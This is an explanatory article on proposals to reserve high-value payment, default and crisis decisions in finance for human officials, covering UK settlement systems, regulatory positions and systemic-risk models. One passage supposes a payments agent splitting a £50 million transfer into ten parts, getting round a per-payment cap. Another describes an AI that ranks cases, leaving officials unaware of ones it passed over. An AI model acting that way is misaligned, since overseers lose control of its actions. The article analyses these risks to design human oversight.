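# Proposals to Reserve Critical Financial Functions from AI Automation: Arguments For and Against

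## How money is settled, how crises are handled, and what AI does today

Some central bankers, regulators and scholars argue that people should keep making certain financial decisions however capable artificial intelligence (AI) becomes. These are decisions that move large sums irrevocably, or that determine what happens to a failing bank or a collapsing market. Reserving such a decision means that it takes effect only if an authorised person makes it, whatever AI contributes beforehand. Few official bodies propose anything so strict, and most recommend weaker forms of human oversight. Critics reply that reservation would be slow and costly, would push activity elsewhere and would often add no safety.

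Machines have moved money for decades. The Bank of England introduced its present type of settlement system in 1996, and software following fixed rules carries out the transfers. The dispute is about whether AI should take over the discretionary work around them: ordering queues when cash is short, sorting out exceptions, setting limits, and declaring that a participant has defaulted.

Settlement is the transfer of money or securities that discharges an obligation. Finality is the point after which nobody can legally undo a settled transfer. Financial market infrastructures are the shared systems for paying, clearing, settling or recording transactions, and a fault in one can affect most of the financial system at once. The Bank of England's annual report on supervising these infrastructures (2026) defines systemic risk narrowly, as the risk that one participant's failure to meet its obligations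 leaves others unable to meet theirs when due. More broadly, the term means the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the economy.

### A large payment, from instruction to finality

Suppose a British company buys a rival for £50 million and has to pay the seller the same day. Two of its officers authorise the payment. Software at the company's bank then checks the balance and the payment limits, screens the names against sanctions lists and looks for signs of fraud. Most payments go through automatically. If a check flags a payment, banks call it an exception, and an employee decides whether to release, query or refuse it.

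The bank next sends an instruction over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use worldwide, to CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system. According to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*, more than 35 institutions use CHAPS directly and several thousand others reach it through them. CHAPS payments settle in the Bank's real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, essentially a ledger of the accounts that banks and other institutions hold at the central bank. Each payment settles individually and in full ("gross"), during the day instead of in a later batch ("real-time").

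The usual alternative is net settlement, which adds up what each bank owes and is owed and moves only the difference. Bacs, the system for salaries and direct debits, works this way. The *Annual Summary of Payment Statistics 2025* (2026) reports that Bacs carried £23.9 billion on an average day in 2025, but only £5.6 billion moved across the RTGS accounts to settle those payments, according to the Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes*. Netting reduces the cash banks need, but it lets them credit their customers before they have received the money from one another. If a bank fails in between, there is a shortfall unless the banks have set cash aside in advance, as Bacs now requires. Gross settlement avoids this risk but requires the paying bank to have the £50 million in its account at the moment of settlement.

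The paying bank can mark a payment urgent or non-urgent. RTGS settles an urgent payment at once if the bank's account holds enough money, while a non-urgent payment joins a queue. Since 2013, matching software has searched the queue for payments to settle simultaneously (Bank of England, 2018). If bank A owes bank B £50 million and B owes A £45 million, settling both together takes £5 million of A's cash. The Bank of England reports that non-urgent payments wait about eight minutes on average. A bank can switch a payment between urgent and non-urgent until it settles. The bank also decides how much cash to hold in the account and whether to borrow more for the day against collateral. Much of this is routine, and a bank can program it. These decisions stop being routine when cash runs short, because a bank that holds back its own payments deprives other banks of money they were counting on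 to make theirs.

When the payment's turn comes, RTGS takes £50 million from one account and adds it to another without anyone at the Bank of England approving the transfer. The transfer is irrevocable, so if the company has paid the wrong account, it can ask for the money back or go to court, but it cannot cancel the payment. The Bank of England notes in its 2023 self-assessment that CHAPS is a designated system under the Settlement Finality Regulations of 1999. This designation protects settled payments from being unwound if the paying bank becomes insolvent.

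People often have to step in when automated settlement fails. On 18 July 2024 a fault at SWIFT stopped CHAPS settlement for 245 minutes, and the system stayed open about 90 minutes late so that every payment submitted could settle that day. On 31 July an expired certificate in the Bank of England's own technology caused a 91-minute disruption and another late close. In July 2021 a network fault interrupted a matching cycle, and staff had to restart it by hand. In August 2023, however, the system recovered automatically from a component failure in three minutes. The Bank publishes these incidents monthly, and most have mundane causes.

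### A securities trade

A share purchase involves more steps. Suppose a pension fund uses a broker to buy £10 million of shares on a London exchange. The exchange's software matches the order with a seller's. A central counterparty then replaces the original contract with two, buying the shares from the seller's side and selling them to the buyer's. If either side defaults, the central counterparty bears the loss. LCH Limited, one of three UK central counterparties, plays this role for a range of securities and derivatives.

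A central counterparty protects itself by collecting collateral from its members. Initial margin, which members post at the start, covers possible falls in the value of their contracts. Software calculates the amount from a model of how far prices might move, then calls for more as prices move. Staff choose the model, decide when a risky member should post more than the formula requires, and limit the positions that members may build up. Sterling payments for LCH's calls settle through CHAPS, so problems in either system quickly affect the other.

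If a member misses a call, somebody has to decide whether it has defaulted. A central counterparty's rulebook lists the events that count as default, but it typically leaves room for judgement over whether and when to declare one. A payment can be late because the member is insolvent or because its connection to a bank has failed. Declaring default too soon could bring down a firm that was only late, while waiting lets losses grow. After declaring a default, the central counterparty takes over the member's positions, hedges them and sells or auctions them. It covers any loss first from what the defaulter has posted, then from some of its own capital and a fund to which all members contribute. The Bank of England has similar discretion over RTGS accounts. According to its self-assessment, its terms set out the actions it *can* take when an account holder defaults.

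Normally nobody defaults and the trade goes on to settle, usually two business days later, though the UK market is preparing to cut that to one. Settlement happens at a central securities depository, which keeps the electronic record of who owns what. The UK's depository, Euroclear UK & International, runs a system called CREST that uses delivery versus payment, meaning the shares move only if the money does. CREST settles in very frequent cycles through the day, and after each one RTGS adjusts the accounts of the banks that pay on their customers' behalf. If the seller does not have the shares, the trade fails to settle, and staff at the firms involved must decide whether to borrow the shares, deliver some of them or wait.

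When a settlement bank runs short of cash during the day, CREST can automatically generate a loan from the Bank of England against securities. This facility supplied an average of £29.7 billion a day in 2017, according to the Bank of England (2018). People have therefore already automated one kind of central bank lending, rather than reserving all of it for themselves. These loans have good collateral, follow a fixed formula and are repaid by evening.

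### The sums involved

The daily values are very large, and the published figures measure different things. The first row of the table comes from the Bank of England's annual report, and the rest come from its settlement statistics.

| System | Daily average | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, all transactions | Over £1 trillion | Securities transactions settled in the depository |
| CREST, within RTGS (Q2 2026) | £478 billion | Debits to settlement banks' accounts after each cycle |
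| CHAPS (Q2 2026) | £412 billion | 215,118 individual payments |
| All RTGS settlement (Q2 2026) | £902 billion | CHAPS, the CREST debits and the net amounts of retail systems |

UK central counterparties clear contracts with a face value of trillions of pounds each day, although the amount anyone stands to lose is far smaller.

Most CHAPS payments are far smaller than the average. The Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics* for late 2025 put the mean payment at £1.7 million and the median at £4,668. CHAPS carried 0.4% of UK payments by number and 91% by value, and 94% of its payments were for £1 million or less. At this year's volumes, roughly 13,000 payments a day are above £1 million. Requiring a person to approve every CHAPS payment would mean about five approvals a second over a twelve-hour day, many for house purchases and other modest sums. If only payments above £1 million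 needed approval, there would be about one every three or four seconds.

### The official decisions in a crisis

Public authorities take over when ordinary arrangements fail. In emergency lending, they decide whether to lend to an institution that cannot raise cash elsewhere, which depends on whether it is solvent but short of cash, or insolvent. Resolution is the official procedure for dealing with a failing bank outside ordinary insolvency. The authorities decide that the bank is failing, and then whether to sell it, run it for a time or impose losses on its creditors. In a trading halt, an exchange or a regulator suspends trading in one security or a whole market. Authorities can also raise or lower capital buffers, the loss-absorbing funds that banks must hold above their minimum requirement. Lowering the buffers in bad times is meant to let banks absorb losses and keep lending.

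Some of this is already automatic. Many exchanges have circuit breakers, preset rules that pause trading when prices move too far, without anyone deciding on the day. Halts that the preset rules don't cover are still discretionary, as is the decision to reopen. Officials make the other three decisions, in some cases by committee vote.

### Three kinds of automation

Fixed-rule software does what its programmers specified. If the account holds £50 million and the instruction is valid, the money moves, and the same input will give the same result tomorrow. RTGS, circuit breakers and the CREST lending facility all work this way. Such software can be complex, as it is for matching queued payments, and it can fail, but an engineer can in principle trace any outcome to a line of code.

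Machine-learning prediction uses a statistical model that a program fits to past data, rather than a rule that someone wrote. The model produces a score or a forecast, such as the chance that a payment is fraudulent or the cash a bank will need by three o'clock. No money moves until a person or a fixed rule acts on the prediction, so someone still has to choose the score at which a payment is stopped.

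An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human direction, towards a goal and within permissions set by its designers. An agent told to get a bank's payments out by the close might forecast incoming cash, reorder the queue, draw on the day's credit and write to another bank to chase a late payment. Fixed rules, predictive models and agents overlap in practice, since an agent can use predictive models and fixed rules can cap what it spends. The question of reservation has become urgent because of agents, since the discretionary jobs in settlement consist largely of reading messages, weighing circumstances and choosing what to do next, which fixed rules never handled well. *The Mills Review*, from the UK's conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take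 them.

### What UK firms let AI do

The best evidence on how far that movement has gone is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026, the fourth in a series. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) gives the main results. The survey received responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of these completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions on agents.

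Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The most common use was supporting decisions, at 80% of firms. At 46% of firms, agents could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy to initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement. The shares overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agents.

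No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to use them in the coming year, for any of the sensitive tasks that the regulators listed, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses. The most common agents helped staff with office work and wrote code.

These percentages are based on 105 firms, so 2% is two firms and 9% is about nine. The firms reported on themselves, and the percentages count firms regardless of size, so a single large bank could move more money through agents than all the small respondents together. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part. The 2% leaves out agents that act within predefined rules, which nearly half of the firms had. Such an agent may take thousands of actions that nobody approves one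 by one. How much this matters depends on what the rules allow, which the percentages do not measure. The percentages are also limited evidence about the infrastructures themselves, because the respondents were mainly firms that use them.

The upward trend in AI use among UK financial firms is clearer than the exact share using it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 58% of firms used some form of AI in 2022 and 75% did in 2024. DIGIT reports 86% for 2026, though the regulators warn that the samples differ.

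The large trading firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater have so far not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report from November. This is company policy, which the firms can drop whenever they like. Rule-based programs have for decades placed orders without a person approving each one.

A person who makes the final decision may still depend heavily on systems from outside the firm. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms in the survey rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

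## What it means to reserve a function for people

A workable rule reserving a function for people has to specify which decision it covers, who may make that decision, what AI may do beforehand, and what happens if nobody decides in time. A supervisor could not enforce a rule that people must "stay in control" of payments, because nobody could say when a bank had broken it.

### The four parts of a reservation

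A reserved decision has to be narrow enough for an outsider to tell when someone has made it. "Payments" is too broad because it covers dozens of decisions. Releasing more than £10 million to an account that the bank has never paid before is a single decision, and so is declaring a clearing member in default. The rule must also specify which direction of an action is reserved for people. For example, an exchange might let software halt trading but require a person to reopen the market, because it judges that a needless halt does less damage than a mistaken reopening.

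The authorised person needs the power to refuse as well as to agree, and the rule should identify the post or committee that holds this power. A rule that requires only "a human" would let a bank give the job to a junior contractor or an employee of the company that supplied the AI, and would not specify who stands in overnight. Some banks require two people to agree, which they call dual authorisation.

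This definition of reservation does not limit what AI does before the decision. AI may gather the data, forecast the outcomes, recommend an answer and fill in the form, as long as nothing takes effect until the authorised person decides. Under a stricter rule, a central bank could forbid the AI to make a recommendation, so that officials form their own view, or require it to show the options it rejected. Whoever writes the rule should explicitly consider how much the AI may do, because an AI that does nearly all the work may leave little for a person to decide.

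The rule also has to specify what happens when nobody responds. If a payment goes out automatically unless someone objects within ten minutes, the staff have only a veto, and the software makes the decision. Under a reservation, a decision takes effect only if a person approves it. Delay can do harm too, since a payment that misses the close may put the payer in default. Urgent decisions therefore need deputies who take over after a set time. They may also need a fallback that people have chosen in advance, such as refusing new trades from a clearing member that may be failing. If the fallback were to let an AI decide, the reservation would tend to lapse in a crisis, when officials are most likely to miss a deadline.

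Suppose a member of a central counterparty misses a margin call at ten in the morning. A rulebook that reserved the declaration of default for people might assign that decision to the chief risk officer, with two named deputies. An AI agent could read the member's messages, check whether the member's bank had a technical fault, estimate the cost of waiting another hour and recommend a course, but it could not declare the default, however strong its evidence. If the chief risk officer had not decided by eleven, a deputy would take over. While the decision was pending, software would keep calculating margin and reject new trades from the member. After a person declared the default, the rulebook could let an agent hedge the member's portfolio.

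### How reservation differs from other human oversight

Official documents use several overlapping terms for human involvement. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists six common forms. People can approve every decision, respond to alerts from the AI, intervene when necessary, set the system's overall limits, shut it down with a kill switch, or hear appeals against its decisions. Only approval of every decision can amount to reserving a function for people, though the two are not quite the same.

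Human approval means that a person must authorise each of a system's actions in advance. A bank usually requires it for a particular AI system, often because it does not yet trust that system, and may drop the requirement once the system has a good record. A reservation applies to a particular decision, whichever system prepares it, and remains in place even if that system has a good record. It does not restrict other decisions. A central counterparty may go for years without having to declare a default, so reserving that decision takes very little staff time.

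Under human monitoring, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This falls short of reservation because the action takes effect whether or not the person is paying attention. The gap matters more when the action cannot be undone. Someone monitoring a chatbot can correct a wrong answer a minute later, but if an agent is sending CHAPS payments, monitoring it or having a kill switch only allows a person to stop further payments, because those already made are final.

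Review after the fact suits decisions that a firm can reverse. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) gives the example of a customer who appeals an AI-assisted loan refusal because they suspect bias. If the appeal succeeds, the bank can still lend, though by then the customer may have lost the house they hoped to buy. A successful appeal helps shareholders much less if the authorities have already sold their bank to a competitor.

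Making a person legally accountable for a decision does not require that a person make it. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, named executives answer to regulators for the parts of a firm they run. The FSB likewise holds that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable when machines do most of the monitoring. An executive can therefore be responsible for a payment she never saw. This gives her a good reason to keep people involved in the riskiest decisions, but she can choose whether to do so.

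### The five human roles in the Mills Review

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), the FCA review led by Sheldon Mills, distinguishes five roles that a person can play as AI takes on more of the work, drawing on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) by Feng and colleagues. The right-hand column below applies the definition of reservation to each role.

| Human role | How the work is divided | Does it satisfy reservation? |
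|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person does the task and uses AI as a tool | Yes |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together | Only if the AI cannot take the final step |
| Consultant | Either the AI recommends and the person decides, or the AI leads and the person gives guidance | Yes if the person decides, no if the person only gives guidance |
| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions and the person authorises key steps | Yes if the reserved decision is a key step and authorisation comes before it takes effect |
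| Observer | The AI acts continuously within agreed limits and the person monitors | No |

The consultant's role is ambiguous because Mills describes it in two ways. In the executive summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, "while the human decides". Later, the AI leads and the human gives guidance, as when an AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks the customer for preferences. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the person is a consultant because the AI consults them. A bank could thus tell its regulator that a treasurer acts as "consultant" to a payments agent without making clear whether she chooses which payments to delay, which would reserve the decision for a person, or the agent chooses after asking how much risk she is willing to take.

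A similar problem arises with approvers. One passage has the AI prepare actions for a person to authorise, while another lets it initiate them too. If an agent has only drafted a transfer, the person can still reject it. But if it has begun to sell a defaulter's bonds and asks for approval halfway through, it has already moved the price, and the person can no longer choose not to sell.

Mills thinks that few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous. He expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls over actions that have high value or serious consequences for a customer. Under this approach, each firm decides whether a person approves an action beforehand, supervises it as it runs or reviews only exceptions. If a regulator reserved certain decisions for people, firms would lose this choice for those decisions. Mills does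 not propose a list of decisions to reserve. His review covers retail finance, so it contains little about central counterparties or failing banks.

### Three hard cases

The most obvious difficulty is an official who signs whatever the AI recommends. A lawyer might say that the function is still reserved because the decision takes effect only with the official's signature, but the official may not be the one making the decision. The FSB calls oversight meaningful only if people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and it recommends that firms investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

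A high rate of agreement with an AI does not by itself show whether an official is exercising judgement. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations and five are wrong. A careful official who catches four of them signs 996, while a careless one signs all 1,000. Few crisis officials will ever face nearly that many cases. Over 50 decisions at the same error rate, there is a 78% chance that the AI makes no mistakes, in which case the two officials have identical records. A supervisor therefore has to check whether the official had time to read the file, could see the underlying data, can give reasons for the decision, and could have refused without fear for their job. Where these conditions are missing, it is more accurate to call the reservation nominal, because the official delays and signs the decision without exercising judgement.

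The second difficulty arises when a person sets limits and an AI acts within them. Suppose a treasurer allows an agent to send payments of up to £5 million each and £200 million a day. She has decided on the limits but not on any of the payments. The bank has reserved the setting of limits for people, which is useful only if the agent cannot change them. The way the bank writes the limits also matters. If it caps only individual payments, an agent could split the £50 million payment in the earlier example into ten parts. It might do so only because smaller payments got through the queue faster, without intending to evade the cap.

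Setting limits for an agent also differs from writing a fixed rule. When Bank of England officials approved the formula for CREST's automatic loans, they in effect decided each case in advance. The treasurer has decided only how much the agent can spend before it has to stop, and the agent chooses which payments to send and in what order. Strictly, neither the loans nor the payments are reserved, since no person decides on them at the time. But the treasurer has delegated far more than the Bank's officials did, so decades of safe experience with fixed rules are not evidence that agents are safe within limits.

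Finally, an AI's role may be limited to choosing which cases people see. Suppose a large bank sends 20,000 payments a day, an AI flags 50 as suspicious, and employees decide what to do with each of those. The bank would comply with a rule that only people may refuse a payment, but it could not claim to comply with a rule that only people may release a suspicious one, because the other 19,950 go out without human review, including any suspicious payments the AI missed.

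The same problem can arise in a central bank. *Old Laws for New Machines*, Biagio Bossone's 2026 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, opens with a scene in an operations room. An AI model has analysed overnight data from thousands of banks, brokers and payment processors, and a red dot appears beside one bank whose payments have suddenly dropped. The analysts investigate. Bossone presents this as AI informing human judgement, which is true for the flagged bank, but the model has also in practice decided that nobody needs to look at the other banks that morning. If it misses a failing bank, officials still have the exclusive power to intervene but don't know that they should use it.

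Officials can reduce this risk without reading every case. They can keep the right to open any case, examine a random sample of those the AI passed over, and set objective triggers, such as a missed payment or a breach of a capital requirement, that send a case to them however the AI ranked it. Using an AI to sort cases is compatible with reservation if these safeguards are in place, because they prevent the AI from deciding alone when officials use the reserved power.

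### Who proposes what

Bossone comes closest to proposing a general reservation. He accepts that AI has legitimate uses in finance but writes that AI systems "must remain tools, not decision-makers". He names monetary policy, financial supervision and crisis management as functions that require human discretion. He also admits that people fail and that policymakers tend to prepare for the previous crisis. His article is a signed opinion piece and does not commit the IMF to his view.

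Bossone's proposal would need much more detail to work as a rule. Supervision includes both closing a bank and returning a form because the figures don't add up, and he seems unlikely to want to stop machines from returning forms. He speaks favourably of prototype tools from the Bank for International Settlements that help supervisors find anomalies in large datasets. He does not say which official must decide, or what should happen if an emergency develops too quickly for officials to respond. Someone could use his principle to draw up a list of reserved decisions, and the rest of the argument depends on whether such a list would make the financial system safer.

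The FSB's position is much weaker overall, though one of its suggestions is more precise than anything in Bossone's article. Its consultation report of June 2026 asks firms for oversight "relevant to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity, and explainability" of each use. For agents that carry out financial transactions, it suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the payment. A bank that adopted both would have reserved its large payments in the full sense, because the decision would be clear, the agent could do all the preparation, and the money would stay where it was if nobody acted. But the FSB lets each firm set the value, and it presents its practices as options rather than an international standard.

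The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026, after a consultation. According to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, the final version calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. This moves the FSB somewhat closer to reservation. As with AI that selects cases, a trigger such as "unusual payment" may leave the agent to judge whether it needs permission. A trigger based on a sum of money or a list of approved recipients would be easier to enforce from outside.

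The FSB also dropped a suggestion from the June draft that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the replacement wording, quoted by The Express Tribune, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The old wording would have been hard to reconcile with reserving functions for people. Banks routinely delegate authority to employees, within limits that rise with seniority and experience, so a firm that thought of its agents as staff might eventually have authorised one to sign on its behalf.

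The final practices remain voluntary, as DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to risk. However, the law firm Skadden argues in its briefing on the June draft, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), that the practices bring together what major regulators already expect and are likely to influence supervisors. If so, a bank that let agents send very large payments without approval would at least have to explain why.

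The European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the European Union, wants people to check AI's work in specific areas. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, argues that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. She wants these checks at numerous points in a long chain of AI processes, not just at the end. That goes beyond final approval in one respect, since a person who sees only the last step may miss an error made near the beginning. But a person can check a credit score without deciding on the loan, and she does not rule out leaving that decision to AI.

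Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepts even more automation in compliance. According to Insurance Journal, he considers the technology good enough to fully automate customer identity checks, and he says banks may already use a high degree of automation there and in fraud detection. He still wants banks to keep "some minimum level of human on the loop", which means monitoring. Both officials spoke in an interview, so their remarks indicate what supervisors look for but are not binding rules.

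Industry objects even to requirements much looser than reserving a function for people. GFMA (2026), an alliance of the main trade associations for banks and securities firms in Europe, Asia and the United States, broadly supported the FSB's draft but asked the FSB to avoid wording that firms or supervisors could read as requiring human oversight in every case. For lower-risk uses and internal office tools, it argued that automated controls, alerts, comparisons with other models and independent testing may work as well as, and last better than, manual reviews that add no value.

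This is a reasonable objection to blanket oversight, but it barely applies to a narrow reservation. Someone can believe that no person needs to check an AI's summary of a meeting and still believe that only a person should declare a default. Two of GFMA's other requests are more relevant to reservation. Its request that the FSB's practices not become prescriptive supervisory expectations would rule out an official list of reserved decisions. It also wants the FSB to state that nobody should presume a process is riskier just because AI now assists with it or has taken it over. Supporters of reservation make roughly that presumption about a few decisions, so they would have to show why handing those decisions to an AI adds risk even when it performs as well as the people it replaces.

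### How close existing law comes

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the best-known legal limit on automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. When no exception applies, Article 22 comes close to reserving the decision for people, because the lender needs a person to make it.

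The exceptions are wide, though. A firm may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. These steps come after the automated decision, so the protection amounts to review. Article 22 also covers only individuals, so it does not apply to a payment between two banks or a clearing member's default.

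Having a human employee at the end of a process does not necessarily take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores and passes them to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The UK has since loosened its rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets firms automate significant decisions more freely, subject to safeguards, and keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data. But the Act still treats a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement, and a signature without real review is not enough to change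 that.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and override or stop the system. The article does not require a person to make the decision. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor an AI that grants and refuses loans by itself, as long as the GDPR allowed it.

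The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out most of the functions discussed here. In finance, it covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. It makes an exception for fraud detection and does not mention settlement, trading or the handling of failing banks. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the duties for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for credit and insurance systems.

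Article 14 contains one true reservation, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Lawmakers did not write a similarly strict rule for finance.

Rules of this strength are rare in finance, and few legislators, regulators or campaigners have proposed one for settlement or crisis decisions. In 2024, Hong Kong's securities regulator told firms using generative AI for high-risk purposes, such as investment advice, to have a person check the output's factual accuracy before it reaches the user. This is a requirement for human approval. It responds to current models' tendency to produce false information, so a regulator could relax it as the models improve.

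The closest example of reserving a function for people comes from health insurance. A law that California passed in 2024 allows insurers to use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or reduce care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. The restriction does not cover approvals, so an insurer can let software approve a request without a doctor seeing it.

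## The risk from fast, similar and irreversible machine actions

An AI may add risk even when it decides as well as the person it replaces, because its record at a single firm is a poor guide to what happens when many firms' systems act together, within seconds, in ways that nobody can reverse. This argument for reservation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI acts faster than people can intervene.
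2. Firms that use similar AI models make the same mistakes at the same time.
3. Nobody can undo certain financial actions.
4. A person should therefore make the decision before such an action takes effect.

At a single bank, speed and irreversibility are enough to make the case for reserving a function from AI. If an AI agent sends £50 million to the wrong account, the payment may be final before anyone at the bank can react. Similarity matters for the financial system as a whole, because healthy firms can usually absorb one firm's mistake, but few firms may be healthy if most have made the same mistake.

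### How similarity changes the odds

Suppose that 100 traders each have a 10% chance of selling a certain share on a given day, and that they decide independently. On average, ten of them sell each day, and the chance that 50 or more sell on the same day is less than one in a hundred billion trillion. If all 100 instead follow one model that recommends selling on one day in ten, the average is still ten sales a day, but all 100 sell on the same day and nobody sells on the other nine. A supervisor who examined each trader separately would notice no change.

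This can happen even if the traders don't all use the same model. If half of them share a model and the rest decide independently, at least 50 still sell together on one day in ten. If the 100 instead use ten unrelated models, with ten traders on each, at least 50 sell together on only about one day in 600. Modest variety therefore greatly reduces the risk, provided the models really differ.

It is hard to tell how much real firms' models differ. Two banks can rent computers from the same cloud company and run different models on them, so the concentration of cloud suppliers does not show how similar the models are. Shared models are a more direct concern. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models from the same family produce similar outcomes, and that models represent the world in more similar ways as they grow larger. If so, firms' models could become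 more alike simply because each firm chooses the best one available. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that the risk to the system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied the agents are, how tightly they are linked and how firms govern them. His framework is conceptual, and he has not tested most of it against data.

Human approval does little to make traders' actions less similar unless supervisors often reject the model's recommendations. If each of the 100 traders has a supervisor who approves nine in ten recommendations, about 90 traders still sell on the bad day.

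### Danielsson and Uthemann's model of a crisis

Real traders also react to what they expect others to do. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) models this mathematically, adapting a framework that economists developed in the 1990s to explain attacks on currencies.

The players are a large number of traders, some human and some AI, who face a shock. Each must either stay or run, which means selling assets or withdrawing funding. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches θ, the financial system's resilience. If θ is 0.3, for example, a crisis occurs when at least 30% of traders run.

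A trader who runs neither gains nor loses anything. A trader who stays pays a cost c, such as the cost of financing a position, and earns b if there is no crisis. Staying therefore yields a net gain of b − c if there is no crisis and a loss of c if there is one. The more traders run, the stronger the reason for each of the others to run too, which economists call strategic complementarity.

No trader knows the system's resilience, θ, or what the others will do. Each has an imprecise private estimate of θ and may also see public information. With private estimates alone, a trader runs if the estimate falls below a cut-off. A trader at the cut-off cannot tell whether the others are more or less worried, and so treats every share of runners from zero to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average, which is zero at the critical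 resilience, θ = c/b. If staying costs 2 and brings in 5 if the system survives, a crisis occurs whenever resilience is below 0.4. At 0.3, the system would have survived if more than 70% of the traders had stayed, but they run because each expects the others to run.

Danielsson and Uthemann consider three ways in which AI changes this. One is that AI may estimate θ more accurately, which leaves the critical resilience at 0.4 but makes traders' behavior change more abruptly around it. Some traders with vague estimates run needlessly at 0.45 and some stay at 0.35, whereas traders with precise estimates all run below 0.4 and never above it.

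AI systems may also rely more on common information, because they share data and designs. If public information is precise enough compared with private estimates, the model no longer has a single outcome, and at the same level of resilience the traders might all run or all stay, depending on what they expect one another to do.

In the model, speed makes crises more likely. People who try to run succeed only with probability p, and those who fail leave their money in the system, which protects everyone else. AI traders always succeed. If a fraction μ of the traders are AI, the critical resilience becomes (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]. In the example above, if people succeed half the time, the critical resilience is 0.2 when all the traders are human, 0.3 when half are AI and 0.4 when all are AI. If every level of resilience between 0 and 1 were equally likely, replacing all the human traders with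 AI would double the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%.

This result assumes that every AI trader gets out in time. In a real market a seller needs a buyer, so some traders will be too late even if all of them are fast. A market of equally fast machines might then be no more fragile than one of equally slow people. Danielsson and Uthemann model the mechanism with formulas but do not estimate its size from market data. They expect AI to reduce everyday volatility while making rare crises faster and more severe.

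Danielsson and Uthemann do not recommend making machines wait for people, although the model seems to support it. They argue that people cannot effectively oversee AI at machine speed, and that a firm can gain an advantage by taking people out of the process. A rule that applied to every firm would remove much of that advantage, but only where the rule was in force. They propose that central banks automate more, through liquidity facilities that activate without human intervention. If traders know that the central bank will step in once prices fall by a certain amount, they gain nothing from strategies that pay off only if prices fall further.

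### Two accidents with older software

Fixed-rule trading programs have already caused losses faster than people could respond. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which US securities and derivatives regulators reconstructed in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed many of the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

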